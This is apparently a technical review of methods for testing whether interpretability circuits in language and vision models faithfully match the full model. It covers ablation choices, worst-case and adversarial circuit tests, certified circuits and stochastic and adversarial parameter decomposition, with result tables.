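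In a discussion of their paper, Miller and colleagues agreed with a reader that "mean ablation" is underspecified unless the dataset used to compute the mean is given. In indirect object identification, averaging over web text removes the information that a name should come next, while Wang and colleagues' averages over similar sentences preserve it.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to make the choice less arbitrary. They ask how well the model could possibly do without a component, and replace the component's output with the constant a* that minimises the average distance between the ablated model's output and the original's:

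a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(X, a), M(X))].

Here M(X, a) is the model's output on prompt X with the component set to a, and L is the distance, such as the KL divergence. The researcher finds a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the average.

Li and Janson distinguish between two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing happens when the replacement value gives later components false information. For example, suppose a component outputs 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half, and the next component squares it. The result is always 9, so it doesn't depend on which value occurred. Mean ablation sets the first component's output to 0 and changes the result from 9 to 0, so all of the damage is spoofing. Optimal ablation sets the output to 3 or −3 and does no damage.

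Among replacements that ignore the prompt, the best constant does the least damage on average. Any other constant does at least as much damage, by definition. A replacement drawn at random does the average of the damage done by the possible constants, which can't be lower than the damage done by the best one.

On indirect object identification, optimal ablation of the median component caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Most of the damage measured with the older methods therefore comes from spoofing. Li and Janson also found smaller circuits with lower loss when they used optimal ablation in pruning.

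This makes optimal ablation a good measure of how much information a component contributes. It is less suitable for detecting circuits that use a different computation from the full model's, because the trained constants can also restore the output when parts that the model uses have been removed.

### What the metric hides

Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's score depends on whether logit differences are averaged before or after calculating the percentage. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5, averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. The score for the indirect object circuit also rose with the number of prompts in the reference set for mean ablation.

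In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time but reproduce none of these errors.

The table shows results for Wang and colleagues' circuit and for circuits that Edge Pruning found. A circuit scores 1 when its average logit difference equals the model's.

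| Circuit | Replacement | Score | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | Mean | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | Resample | 0.64 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | Optimal | 0.91 | 100% | 10.0% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | Mean | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | Resample | 1.00 | 93.7% | 17.6% |
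| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | Optimal | 0.97 | 99.2% | 15.2% |

Circuits agree with the model much less often on its errors than on its correct answers, whichever replacement value is used. A circuit can have a perfect score of 1.00 and reproduce only 17.6% of the errors. Edge Pruning has the same problem, even though it minimises the KL divergence from the model's whole output distribution. Errors make up less than 1% of the prompts, so they have little effect on an average. When Zhang and colleagues gave them half the weight in an ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

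The circuit matched the model's errors less often than its correct answers, even when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close to a tie. With mean ablation, the 26-head circuit matched 94.9% of those correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. The gap is therefore not fully explained by errors being near ties that a small disturbance could flip.

The 26-head circuit omits some causes of GPT-2 small's errors. Restoring 63 combinations of head and token position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. Replacing that information with information from the same sentence with "snack" as the object restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. GPT-2 small's choice of name therefore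 depends partly on what is being given.

### What counts as a part

A circuit's score also depends on the unit of pruning. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit in terms of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, and the scores were substantially higher. When they ablated edges at specific token positions, which best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores.

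Finer units describe a mechanism more precisely, but they also give a search more possible circuits, some of which may use a different mechanism from the model's. GPT-2 small's 144 heads allow about 10^43 circuits, while a network with 10,000 nodes allows about 10^3,010. The search could find the pronoun circuit with the even attention pattern only because it could remove a head's query and key nodes and keep its value nodes. If the units had been whole heads, keeping the head would have kept its queries and keys too.

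Drori would like to see similar tests of attribution graphs, which trace how learned features influence one another, and expects these graphs to do better because their pruning does not directly minimise the final loss. However, the features can also introduce errors. Some of these graphs take their features from transcoders, which are trained to replace parts of a model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies transcoders in a toy model with a known mechanism, where they can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step ones that produces the same behaviour.

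There is no agreed way to measure mechanistic faithfulness directly. Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was removed from the model, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning, and Drori suspects that they only keep activations in their normal range. A low score may therefore be weak evidence that a circuit uses a different mechanism from the model.

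### The lottery ticket objection and a proposed test

Drori cited earlier work in which masks alone made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. One commenter asked whether this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim that a large random network contains small subnetworks that train well. The commenter argued by analogy that searching through enough random pieces of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, but this doesn't prove that a screw's shape reveals nothing about its purpose.

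Drori replied that the lottery ticket hypothesis concerns subnetworks that reach good accuracy after training, whereas the subnetworks in the cited work were untrained. The commenter accepted the correction. The analogy is still partly relevant, because success on random weights shows that good performance alone can't establish that a circuit is what the model uses, though it doesn't show that a circuit from a trained model is meaningless. Drori's direct comparison of nodes in the circuit and in the model is stronger evidence and doesn't depend on the random networks.

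The commenter who described the cancelling parts also proposed ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the removed nodes, instead of all of them at once, to expose circuits that depend on cancellation. The commenter expects this to make freezing the divisors unnecessary as well. In the normalisation example, restoring the unrelated content raises the divisor from 0.28 to 5.66 and shrinks the circuit's signal from 1.41 to 0.07.

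Bushnaq and colleagues built this requirement into their method. They write in their announcement that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying the right parts, and that this casts doubt on the subnetworks found by most other methods.

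## Worst-case tests of a finished circuit

Most faithfulness scores average over many prompts and test the circuit in only one way, with all the removed parts replaced at once. A worst-case test instead checks whether the circuit matches the target model in every case within some range, so a single mismatch is enough to fail it. Researchers have varied which parts they remove, which prompt they use, and which values replace the removed parts.

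### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model

Wang and colleagues worried that their circuit for indirect object identification might leave out redundant heads. They called a circuit complete if it still behaves like the model after both lose the same heads:

For every subset K of the circuit C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small.

Here M is the model, C is the circuit, and C \ K and M \ K are the circuit and the model without the heads in K. F is the average logit difference. The incompleteness score is the gap between F(C \ K) and F(M \ K). When K is empty, it is the difference in performance between the circuit and the model.

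In the redundant pair, y = max(a, b) with a = b = 1, the circuit {a} gives the right output. But if K = {a} is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's output falls to 0 while the model still outputs 1 because b remains. The circuit {a, b} matches the model for every K.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads, and finally a greedy search. The search starts with an empty set K, draws ten random heads from the rest of the circuit, adds to K the one whose removal changes the circuit's logit difference most, and repeats.

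The random subsets and the whole classes gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of its subsets combined two Name Mover Heads with three heads from earlier steps of the algorithm. Wang and colleagues couldn't explain why these combinations were so damaging. The search may have missed worse ones, because it ranks heads by their effect on the circuit alone, not by the gap between circuit and model.

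"Interpretability in the Wild" ran the same tests on a simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads. This circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

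When Gong and colleagues added the missing backup heads their method had identified to an incomplete version of the circuit, their measure of incompleteness fell by about half, from 0.47 to 0.24.

Removing only the whole circuit, as Yu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues did, takes less computation. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses logic gates to work out which omissions this check can detect. Suppose that A1 and A2 both feed B, and the circuit includes A1 but not A2. If B needs only one of them, A2 keeps working after the circuit is removed, so the damage is smaller than it should be and the check detects the omission. If B needs both, removing A1 already breaks B, so the check can't detect that A2 is missing. An ordinary faithfulness test can, because the circuit fails without A2.

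The whole model is always complete, so completeness alone would reward large circuits. Wang and colleagues also required that removing each head make a difference once some set of other heads has been removed. Every head passed, but removing the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 1% of the model's total. This requirement is lenient because the researcher can choose a different set for each head.

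The completeness test also misses the cancelling pair in y = 2 + a + b, where a = 3 and b = −3. The empty circuit outputs 2, as the model does, and it has no parts to remove, so there is nothing else to test. The test removes parts that the circuit kept, but it never restores only some of the parts that the circuit left out.

### Changing the prompt

A circuit can also fail on particular prompts that an average hides. The claim to test is:

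For every prompt x and every corrupted prompt x′, the KL divergence between M(x) and C(x, x′) is small.

Here C(x, x′) is the circuit's output on x when every removed edge carries its value from x′. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) ran this test on three circuits from earlier work. Two were in GPT-2 small, for indirect object identification and the greater-than task, and one was in a four-layer model, for completing Python documentation. For each task, the paper sampled 1,000 original and 1,000 corrupted prompts, tried all million pairs, and recorded the largest divergences.

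The original studies matched each prompt with a similar corrupted one. In indirect object identification, for example, the two prompts mentioned the same place and object. In their main test, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any pairing, and they reported results for matched pairs separately.

| Task | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
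| Indirect object identification | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Documentation | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Documentation | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With unrestricted pairing, the indirect object circuit does far worse on average than guessing randomly between the two names, which would score about 0.69. The worst pair used the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model completes it with "Tiffany", and the circuit completes it with "them".

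Whether this test is fair is debatable. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that it is, because the proposed algorithm finds the repeated name and should not depend on the place or the object. But a corrupted prompt about a different scene can give the circuit misleading information. Seven of the ten worst documentation pairs used the same corrupted prompt, a function with an argument called "file". The circuit predicted "file" all seven times, although the original function had no such argument. This shows that the removed parts can strongly influence the answer, but not that the model relies on them in normal use.

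The matched pairs are therefore better evidence against the circuits. The worst divergence for indirect object identification was still 8.83, about 15 standard deviations above the mean. In one of the worst matched cases, the sentence ended "Jacob gave a necklace to", and the circuit predicted "Jacob" where the model predicted "Stephen".

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, activate parts of the model outside the circuit. This is only a guess. Among the ten worst unrestricted pairs, the original prompt mentions a basketball four times, as often as a kiss, and the dataset has only eight objects.

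The greater-than circuit did much better. Its worst cases pair a late year, such as 1694, with an early one, such as 1601. Few endings are possible after 94 and almost any is possible after 01, so the correct distributions for the two prompts are very different. Still, the circuit's most likely answer matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases.

### Testing a circuit on other versions of its task

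All these prompts came from the templates that the circuits were built for. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed the kind of prompt and tested a broader claim:

For any two variants i and j of a task, the circuit found on i is about as faithful on j as the circuit found on j.

They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. For example, some of the indirect object sentences involved three people, and others used single letters instead of names. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in each of three models, GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, keeping the top 5% of edges. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

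| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the model is given a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and is asked what one of the boxes contains. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

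The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for different variants of a task. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other, or the 5% limit may have cut edges that matter little on one variant and a lot on another.

Finding a circuit on a wider mixture of prompts makes it more faithful across them, but not necessarily easier to explain. When Rai and colleagues used an equal mix of addition and entity binding prompts, the resulting circuit in Llama-3.1 scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity binding circuit. The mixed circuit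 was mostly a combination of two mechanisms, which was not apparent from its high scores.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. This separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In four of the seven, the new circuits also clearly specialised in different variants, whereas circuits from random groups did so in only two. On the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than random.

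### Proving that a circuit matches within a range

Unlike sampling, a proof can cover a continuous range of inputs. Hadad and colleagues define two kinds of robust circuit for image models. In both definitions, ε limits how much each pixel can change and δ is the largest permitted difference in the output.

A circuit is input-robust if, for every input within ε of a chosen image, its output is within δ of the model's. The removed parts stay at fixed values, which are zeros in the experiments.

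A circuit is patching-robust around an image x if its output on x stays within δ of the model's when the removed parts are set to the values they take on any input z within ε of x.

Hadad and colleagues prove these properties with a neural network verifier, a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a forbidden output, and determines whether any input in the range produces that output. The verifier handles one network at a time, so they combine the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network.

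1. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input z. In the copy, the removed parts are fixed at zero.
2. For patching robustness, the copy of the circuit receives x and the full model receives z. Extra connections carry the model's activations on z into the places of the removed parts.
3. The forbidden output is a difference of more than δ between the circuit's score for the correct class and the model's. In the patching test, the model's score is the one it gives on x.
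4. If the verifier proves that no input in the range produces such a difference, the circuit is certified.

They then run the usual greedy search, but remove a component only if the verifier certifies the remaining circuit. For comparison, they run the same search with a test on only the chosen images, then use the verifier to check whether the resulting circuit is robust. The table shows average circuit sizes. The ordinary circuits in the patching rows come from mean ablation.

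| Test | Dataset | Components in the network | Ordinary circuit size | Ordinary circuits that are robust | Certified circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Input | Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Input | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Input | Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |
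| Patching | Digits | 31 neurons | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 |
| Patching | Objects | 72 filters | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 |
| Patching | Traffic signs | 48 filters | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 |
| Patching | Runways | 8 filters | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 |

All the certified circuits were robust by construction, but most ordinary circuits weren't. In the input test, the certified circuits were only 2% to 26% larger than the ordinary ones. This small difference in size depends on allowing only a narrow range of input changes. For digits, the main experiment let each pixel change by 0.01. At 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits were robust, and the certified circuits kept about 29 of the 31 neurons.

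The patching test is weak when the range is narrow. The replacement values come from images almost identical to x, so the removed parts still carry nearly all their information about x. If ε were 0, the removed parts would keep their original values and even the empty circuit would pass. This probably explains why the certified digit circuits were smaller than those from mean ablation. The certified circuits had about 11 neurons at ε = 0.005, compared with 23 at 0.05.

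Verification is also slow. Finding a certified circuit for the object classifier took about 50 minutes in the input test and 90 minutes in the patching test, while the ordinary search took less than a second. Each circuit covered only three images of the same class. Some checks timed out, and Hadad and colleagues excluded them from the robustness percentages. These included 31% of the object classifier's cases in the patching test. The largest of these networks has 72 components, far fewer than GPT-2 small, so nobody can yet certify language model circuits in this way.

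### Comparison with random circuits

A much easier test is whether a circuit beats most random circuits of the same size. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until they had enough edges. The circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than were significantly more faithful than random circuits, even when the random ones had 90% of the model's edges. But both failed all three stricter tests, which checked whether the circuit performed as well as the model, whether removing it destroyed all information about the task, and whether every edge was needed. Removing about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, or a fifth of the indirect object circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared discovered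 and random circuits in four models, at the size where the discovered circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, and found gaps of 86 to 94 percentage points. The random circuits therefore scored about zero or below, so beating them shows only that the search found something relevant to the task.

### Failed attacks and proofs

A successful attack disproves a claim that covers every case, but the claim may have been stricter than necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that an adversary can exploit random interference from parts the model isn't using, and so rule out explanations that most people would accept. They suggest that failures may not matter if researchers are unlikely to encounter them.

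A failed attack shows only that a particular search found no counterexample. If Wang and colleagues had tested only the random subsets and whole classes, they would have had good reason to call their circuit complete.

Random sampling can support a more precise claim by bounding a percentile, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many independent samples this requires. For example, after testing 1,049 random pairs of prompts, a researcher can be 95% confident that at least 99% of all such pairs have a divergence no larger than the sixth-largest one observed. This doesn't limit how large the divergence can be for the remaining 1%, and it doesn't apply to prompts from a different source.

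A proof covers every case in its range, including those nobody would think to test, but it doesn't cover cases outside that range or any other property. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) prove a different property, that a circuit stays the same under any small change to the set of examples used to find it. They delete examples at random, repeat the search 1,000 times, and keep only the components that the search selects consistently. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. On GPT-2 small, the method matched the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits on three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer edges.

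But a search that makes the same mistake every time would also pass. In the vision experiments, each circuit was specific to one class of image and tested only on that class. On one difficult set of photographs, the circuits were 94% accurate and the full model was 7% accurate. A circuit that always named its own class would score 100%, so this result shows that the circuits are good at recognising their class, but not that they work as the model does.

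A circuit can be proven robust to patching and still omit parts that cancel each other. Suppose y = 2 + a + b, where a always equals the input z and b always equals −z. The empty circuit passes for every z because both replacement values come from the same input and add up to 0. Taking a from one input and b from another would reveal the omission, as would an adversarial mask that restores only one of them.

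## Causal importance: parts that can be removed in any combination

A circuit that omits a cancelling pair passes any test that removes both parts together, but it fails if the test restores just one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues make such partial restorations part of their definition of an important component. For a given input x, let K be the set of components that count as important. The usual test requires K alone to reproduce the target model's output. Their test requires the same of every set that contains K:

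For every set S that contains K, f(x | S) ≈ f(x | all components).

Here f(x | S) is the output when only the components in S are present. The requirement also covers partial removal, so scaling an unimportant component to any fraction of its normal strength must leave the output nearly unchanged.

The table lists the two toy models' outputs for every permitted combination of whole parts. The first number in each cell is the output with all the unimportant parts removed, which is the only output the usual test checks.

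| Parts counted as important | Redundant pair (target output 1) | Cancelling pair (target output 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 5, −1, 2 |
| Only a | 1, 1 | 5, 2 |
| Only b | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Both | 1 | 2 |

In the redundant pair, only one part has to count as important, and it can be either one. In the cancelling pair, both parts have to count as important, because restoring a alone gives 5 and restoring b alone gives −1. The empty circuit passes the usual test but fails this one.

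This test is also monotonic in Hadad and colleagues' sense. If K passes, so does any set K′ that contains K, because every set that contains K′ also contains K. A single greedy pass would therefore end at a subset-minimal circuit. However, each check can require too much computation, since a circuit that leaves out n components has 2ⁿ combinations to try.

The test does not reveal backups. In the redundant pair, {a} passes although b could do the same job, so a component can be important in this sense even though the output does not depend on it. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would detect b.

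### Splitting the weights instead of the architecture

The criterion can apply to heads or neurons, but it comes from parameter decomposition, which divides up the network's weights. A single head or neuron may do several unrelated jobs, and one job may be spread over several heads. Parameter decomposition looks for better units by writing each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ.

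Each term UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. It multiplies U by the dot product of the input and V. If V = (1, −1) and U = (0, 2), the input (3, 1) gives a dot product of 3 − 1 = 2 and an output of (0, 4). The remainder Δ is the original matrix minus the sum of the subcomponents, so including it makes the decomposition exact.

The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. This matters because networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, and each feature may need its own subcomponent.

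Removing a subcomponent means multiplying its term by 0, which is zero ablation of its contribution. This fixes the replacement value at zero, so there is no separate replacement activation to choose. As a result, a subcomponent that writes the same useful constant on every token will count as important on every token.

### From gradient estimates to random masks

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., January 2025) introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD component spans the whole network, and the components sum to the network's weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, keeps the top k, and trains those k to reproduce the target model's output.

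Braun and colleagues considered measuring importance by ablating the components in every combination, but this would have taken far too many forward passes. APD therefore tests one ablation per input, removing all components outside the top k at once. It recovered known mechanisms in three toy models. However, each component took as much memory as the whole network, and the results were very sensitive to k, whose right value nobody would know in advance for a real model.

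*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced APD's whole-network components with rank-one subcomponents. The method, SPD, learns to predict which subcomponents matter and tests the predictions with random partial ablations. One toy model compresses five features into two dimensions. Given 20 subcomponents, SPD used five, one per feature, and left the other 15 close to zero. The five matched the original weights in size to within about 1%, whereas APD's components had shrunk by about 10%.

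In another toy model, 50 neurons compute 100 functions. APD had divided the matrix that writes the results into 100 parts, one per function, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that are all active together and so act as a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's split to a bad choice of k. They had not been sure beforehand what the right answer was, so this result supports SPD less strongly than the result on the five-feature model, where the mechanisms were known.

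Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025). They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed the current token last time. They also decomposed one layer of GPT-2 small, where they found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

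Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was the first in this line of work to decompose a whole language model. It keeps SPD's random masks and adds masks optimised to do as much damage as possible, as well as a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to larger language models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b, using a transformer to predict which components matter.

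### Predicting importance for each token

SPD and VPD assign every subcomponent a causal importance g on every token. A g of 0 means the subcomponent can be removed freely on that token, and a g of 1 means it must stay. Measuring g directly would require trying every combination of removals, so a second neural network learns to predict it.

In SPD, each subcomponent has its own tiny predictor, whose only input is the dot product of the incoming vector with the subcomponent's input direction. VPD uses one eight-layer transformer for all subcomponents. This transformer takes in the activations entering every decomposed matrix at every position in the text, including later ones. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model being decomposed.

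The predictor affects the masked model's output only by setting limits on the masks, and Bushnaq and colleagues argued in 2025 that any way of predicting g would do in principle. This is reasonable if the ablations test the predictions rigorously. If they don't, a powerful predictor can select convenient subcomponents for each token that have little to do with how the model works.

### A permitted range instead of a fixed mask

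The mask m for a subcomponent on a token is

m = g + (1 − g) · r, with r between 0 and 1.

The causal importance g is the lowest mask value the test can use. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask equals r and can take any value from 0 to 1. If g is 0.95, the mask lies between 0.95 and 1, so the test removes between 0 and 5% of the subcomponent. The remainder Δ always has a g of 0, so it must be removable too.

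Setting every r to 0 gives causal importance masking, in which each subcomponent is ablated as far as its g allows. Setting every r to 1 restores the target model. Each subcomponent has its own r, and the criterion requires the output to stay the same for every combination of r values from 0 to 1. Methods such as Edge Pruning learn a mask and ablate with it directly, so they test only the equivalent of setting every r to 0.

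### The training losses

A predictor that always answered 1 would pass every test, since nothing would ever be removed. The importance minimality loss prevents this by penalising large values:

L_min = the average over tokens of Σ gᵖ, summed over all subcomponents.

VPD lowers the exponent p steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. A g of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty at the start and about 0.76 at the end, while a g of 1 always adds 1. The penalty is therefore easy to optimise at first and later comes closer to counting the subcomponents with non-zero importance.

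The stochastic reconstruction loss tests the predictions:

L_stoch = D(output with masked weights, output of the target model), with each r drawn at random between 0 and 1.

For language models, D is the KL divergence. Each training step draws new values of r, and one draw per step works about as well as several. VPD also varies how many weight matrices it masks at each position, which covers a wider mix of ablations.

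The random draws add a penalty for marking both parts of the cancelling pair as unimportant. In that case, the output is 2 + 3m_a − 3m_b, with m_a and m_b drawn separately, and the average squared error is 1.5, whereas causal importance masking gives an error of 0. The average error rises to 3 if only one part is marked as important, and falls to 0 only if both are.

Random masks are less effective when parts are redundant. If neither part of the redundant pair is marked as important, the output is the larger of two random numbers, and the average squared error is 1/6, compared with 1 when both parts are removed. With ten redundant parts, the error falls to about 0.015, because all ten masks are almost never small at once. With a penalty of 0.1 per important part, the training loss would therefore be lower if none were marked, even though removing all ten destroys the output. Averages over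 random masks can hide failures like this, which is why VPD also searches for damaging masks.

VPD's remaining penalty, the frequency penalty, discourages subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. The minimality loss doesn't favor splitting such a subcomponent, because one half or the other would be needed whenever the whole was. The frequency penalty multiplies a subcomponent's total importance by log₂(1 + that total). A subcomponent with a g of 1 on eight tokens has a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25. Splitting it into two subcomponents that each cover four of those tokens reduces the total penalty to about 19.

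### The decomposed language model

The target model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on The Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, six per layer, but not the embeddings. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 had an average causal importance above one in a million. On a typical token, 205 of these 9,972 (2.1%) have a non-zero g. This is eight or nine per matrix on average, while the original matrices have a rank of up to 768.

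The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts ordinary text under different masks, always without the remainder. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the next token, so lower is better. The last column gives the percentage of its training that the target model needed to reach the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
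| All subcomponents whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Stochastic masking | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Whole if g is above 0, otherwise removed | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Whole if g is above 0.1, otherwise removed | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Causal importance masking | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Whole if g is above 0.5, otherwise removed | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents together reproduce the model almost perfectly, so the remainder does little. Stochastic masking does better than causal importance masking partly because it leaves, on average, half of every subcomponent that has a g of 0. Under causal importance masking, the loss rises by 0.28, so the model typically gives the correct next token about a quarter less probability. Measured by training effort, this is a large loss of ability, but all 24 matrices are running on a few subcomponents each.

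### Why VPD does not train on causal importance masking

Adding that mask to VPD's training loss could easily improve its score in the causal importance row. Bushnaq and colleagues say that reconstruction would then be almost perfect, but that this wouldn't show that the decomposition captured more of the model's computation. They use the score only as a check on a finished decomposition.

A small example shows how such training could go wrong. Suppose a matrix copies a vector of two numbers, and every input points in one of four directions, at 0°, 45°, 90° or 135°. One natural decomposition has two subcomponents, one for each number, and a diagonal input such as (1, 1) needs both. Another decomposition could have four subcomponents, each of which copies the part of the input along one of the four directions. On any input, the matching subcomponent gives exactly the right output by itself,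 so only one has to count as important.

Causal importance masking gives this decomposition a perfect score and a lower minimality loss than the natural one. The four subcomponents add up to twice the original matrix, but the remainder Δ can subtract the excess. The decomposition fails when unimportant subcomponents are restored. On the input (1, 0), the 0° subcomponent writes (1, 0), and restoring the 45° one adds (0.5, 0.5), giving (1.5, 0.5), which is too large and points in the wrong direction.

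Methods that decompose activations often divide one general feature into many narrow ones when given more components, a failure called feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues tested for it by giving VPD between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which imitate a model's MLP layers, the number active grew almost in proportion to the total.

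They also looked for features in a small decomposition that matched more than one feature in a larger one. This was true of 57% of the features in one type of transcoder but only 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. These results fit the argument about restoring subcomponents, but they don't isolate the effect of restoring them, because transcoders differ from VPD in other ways, including what they decompose.

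### The lookup table

Bushnaq and colleagues take the same problem to its extreme with a decomposition that explains nothing:

1. For every input x in the training data, invent a component θ_x that produces the target model's output on x by itself.
2. Give θ_x a causal importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input.
3. Add one last component, equal to the original weights minus all the invented ones, and give it an importance of 0 everywhere.

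The components add up exactly to the original weights, each input needs only one of them, and causal importance masking reproduces every output perfectly. But the invented components are a lookup table of the training data. They have nothing to do with how the network computes and would not help on a new input.

The strict criterion rules out this decomposition. On input x, the components invented for other inputs all have importance 0, so the test may restore any of them, and their outputs would interfere with the correct output.

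### Combining explanations of single prompts

The second argument for the criterion is that it lets researchers combine explanations of single prompts. Suppose that the important components are K₁ on one prompt and K₂ on another. The union of K₁ and K₂ contains both sets, so by the criterion it must reproduce the output on both prompts. Researchers could therefore build up from single prompts to an account of one behaviour, and then to larger parts of the model.

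Under the weaker test, the union of circuits found on separate prompts can give the wrong output. In the toy model y = 2 + a + b, suppose the first prompt has a = 3 and b = −3, so y is 2, and the second has a = 3 and b = 0, so y is 5. The smallest circuits that pass the weaker test are the empty circuit for the first prompt and {a} for the second. Their union, {a}, gives 5 on the first prompt instead of 2. The strict criterion requires {a, b} on the first prompt and {a} on the second, and their union, {a, b}, gives the correct output on both.

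This argument assumes that the outputs match closely under every permitted mask, but in practice the match is approximate. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for explanations to combine, or how robust it would need to be.

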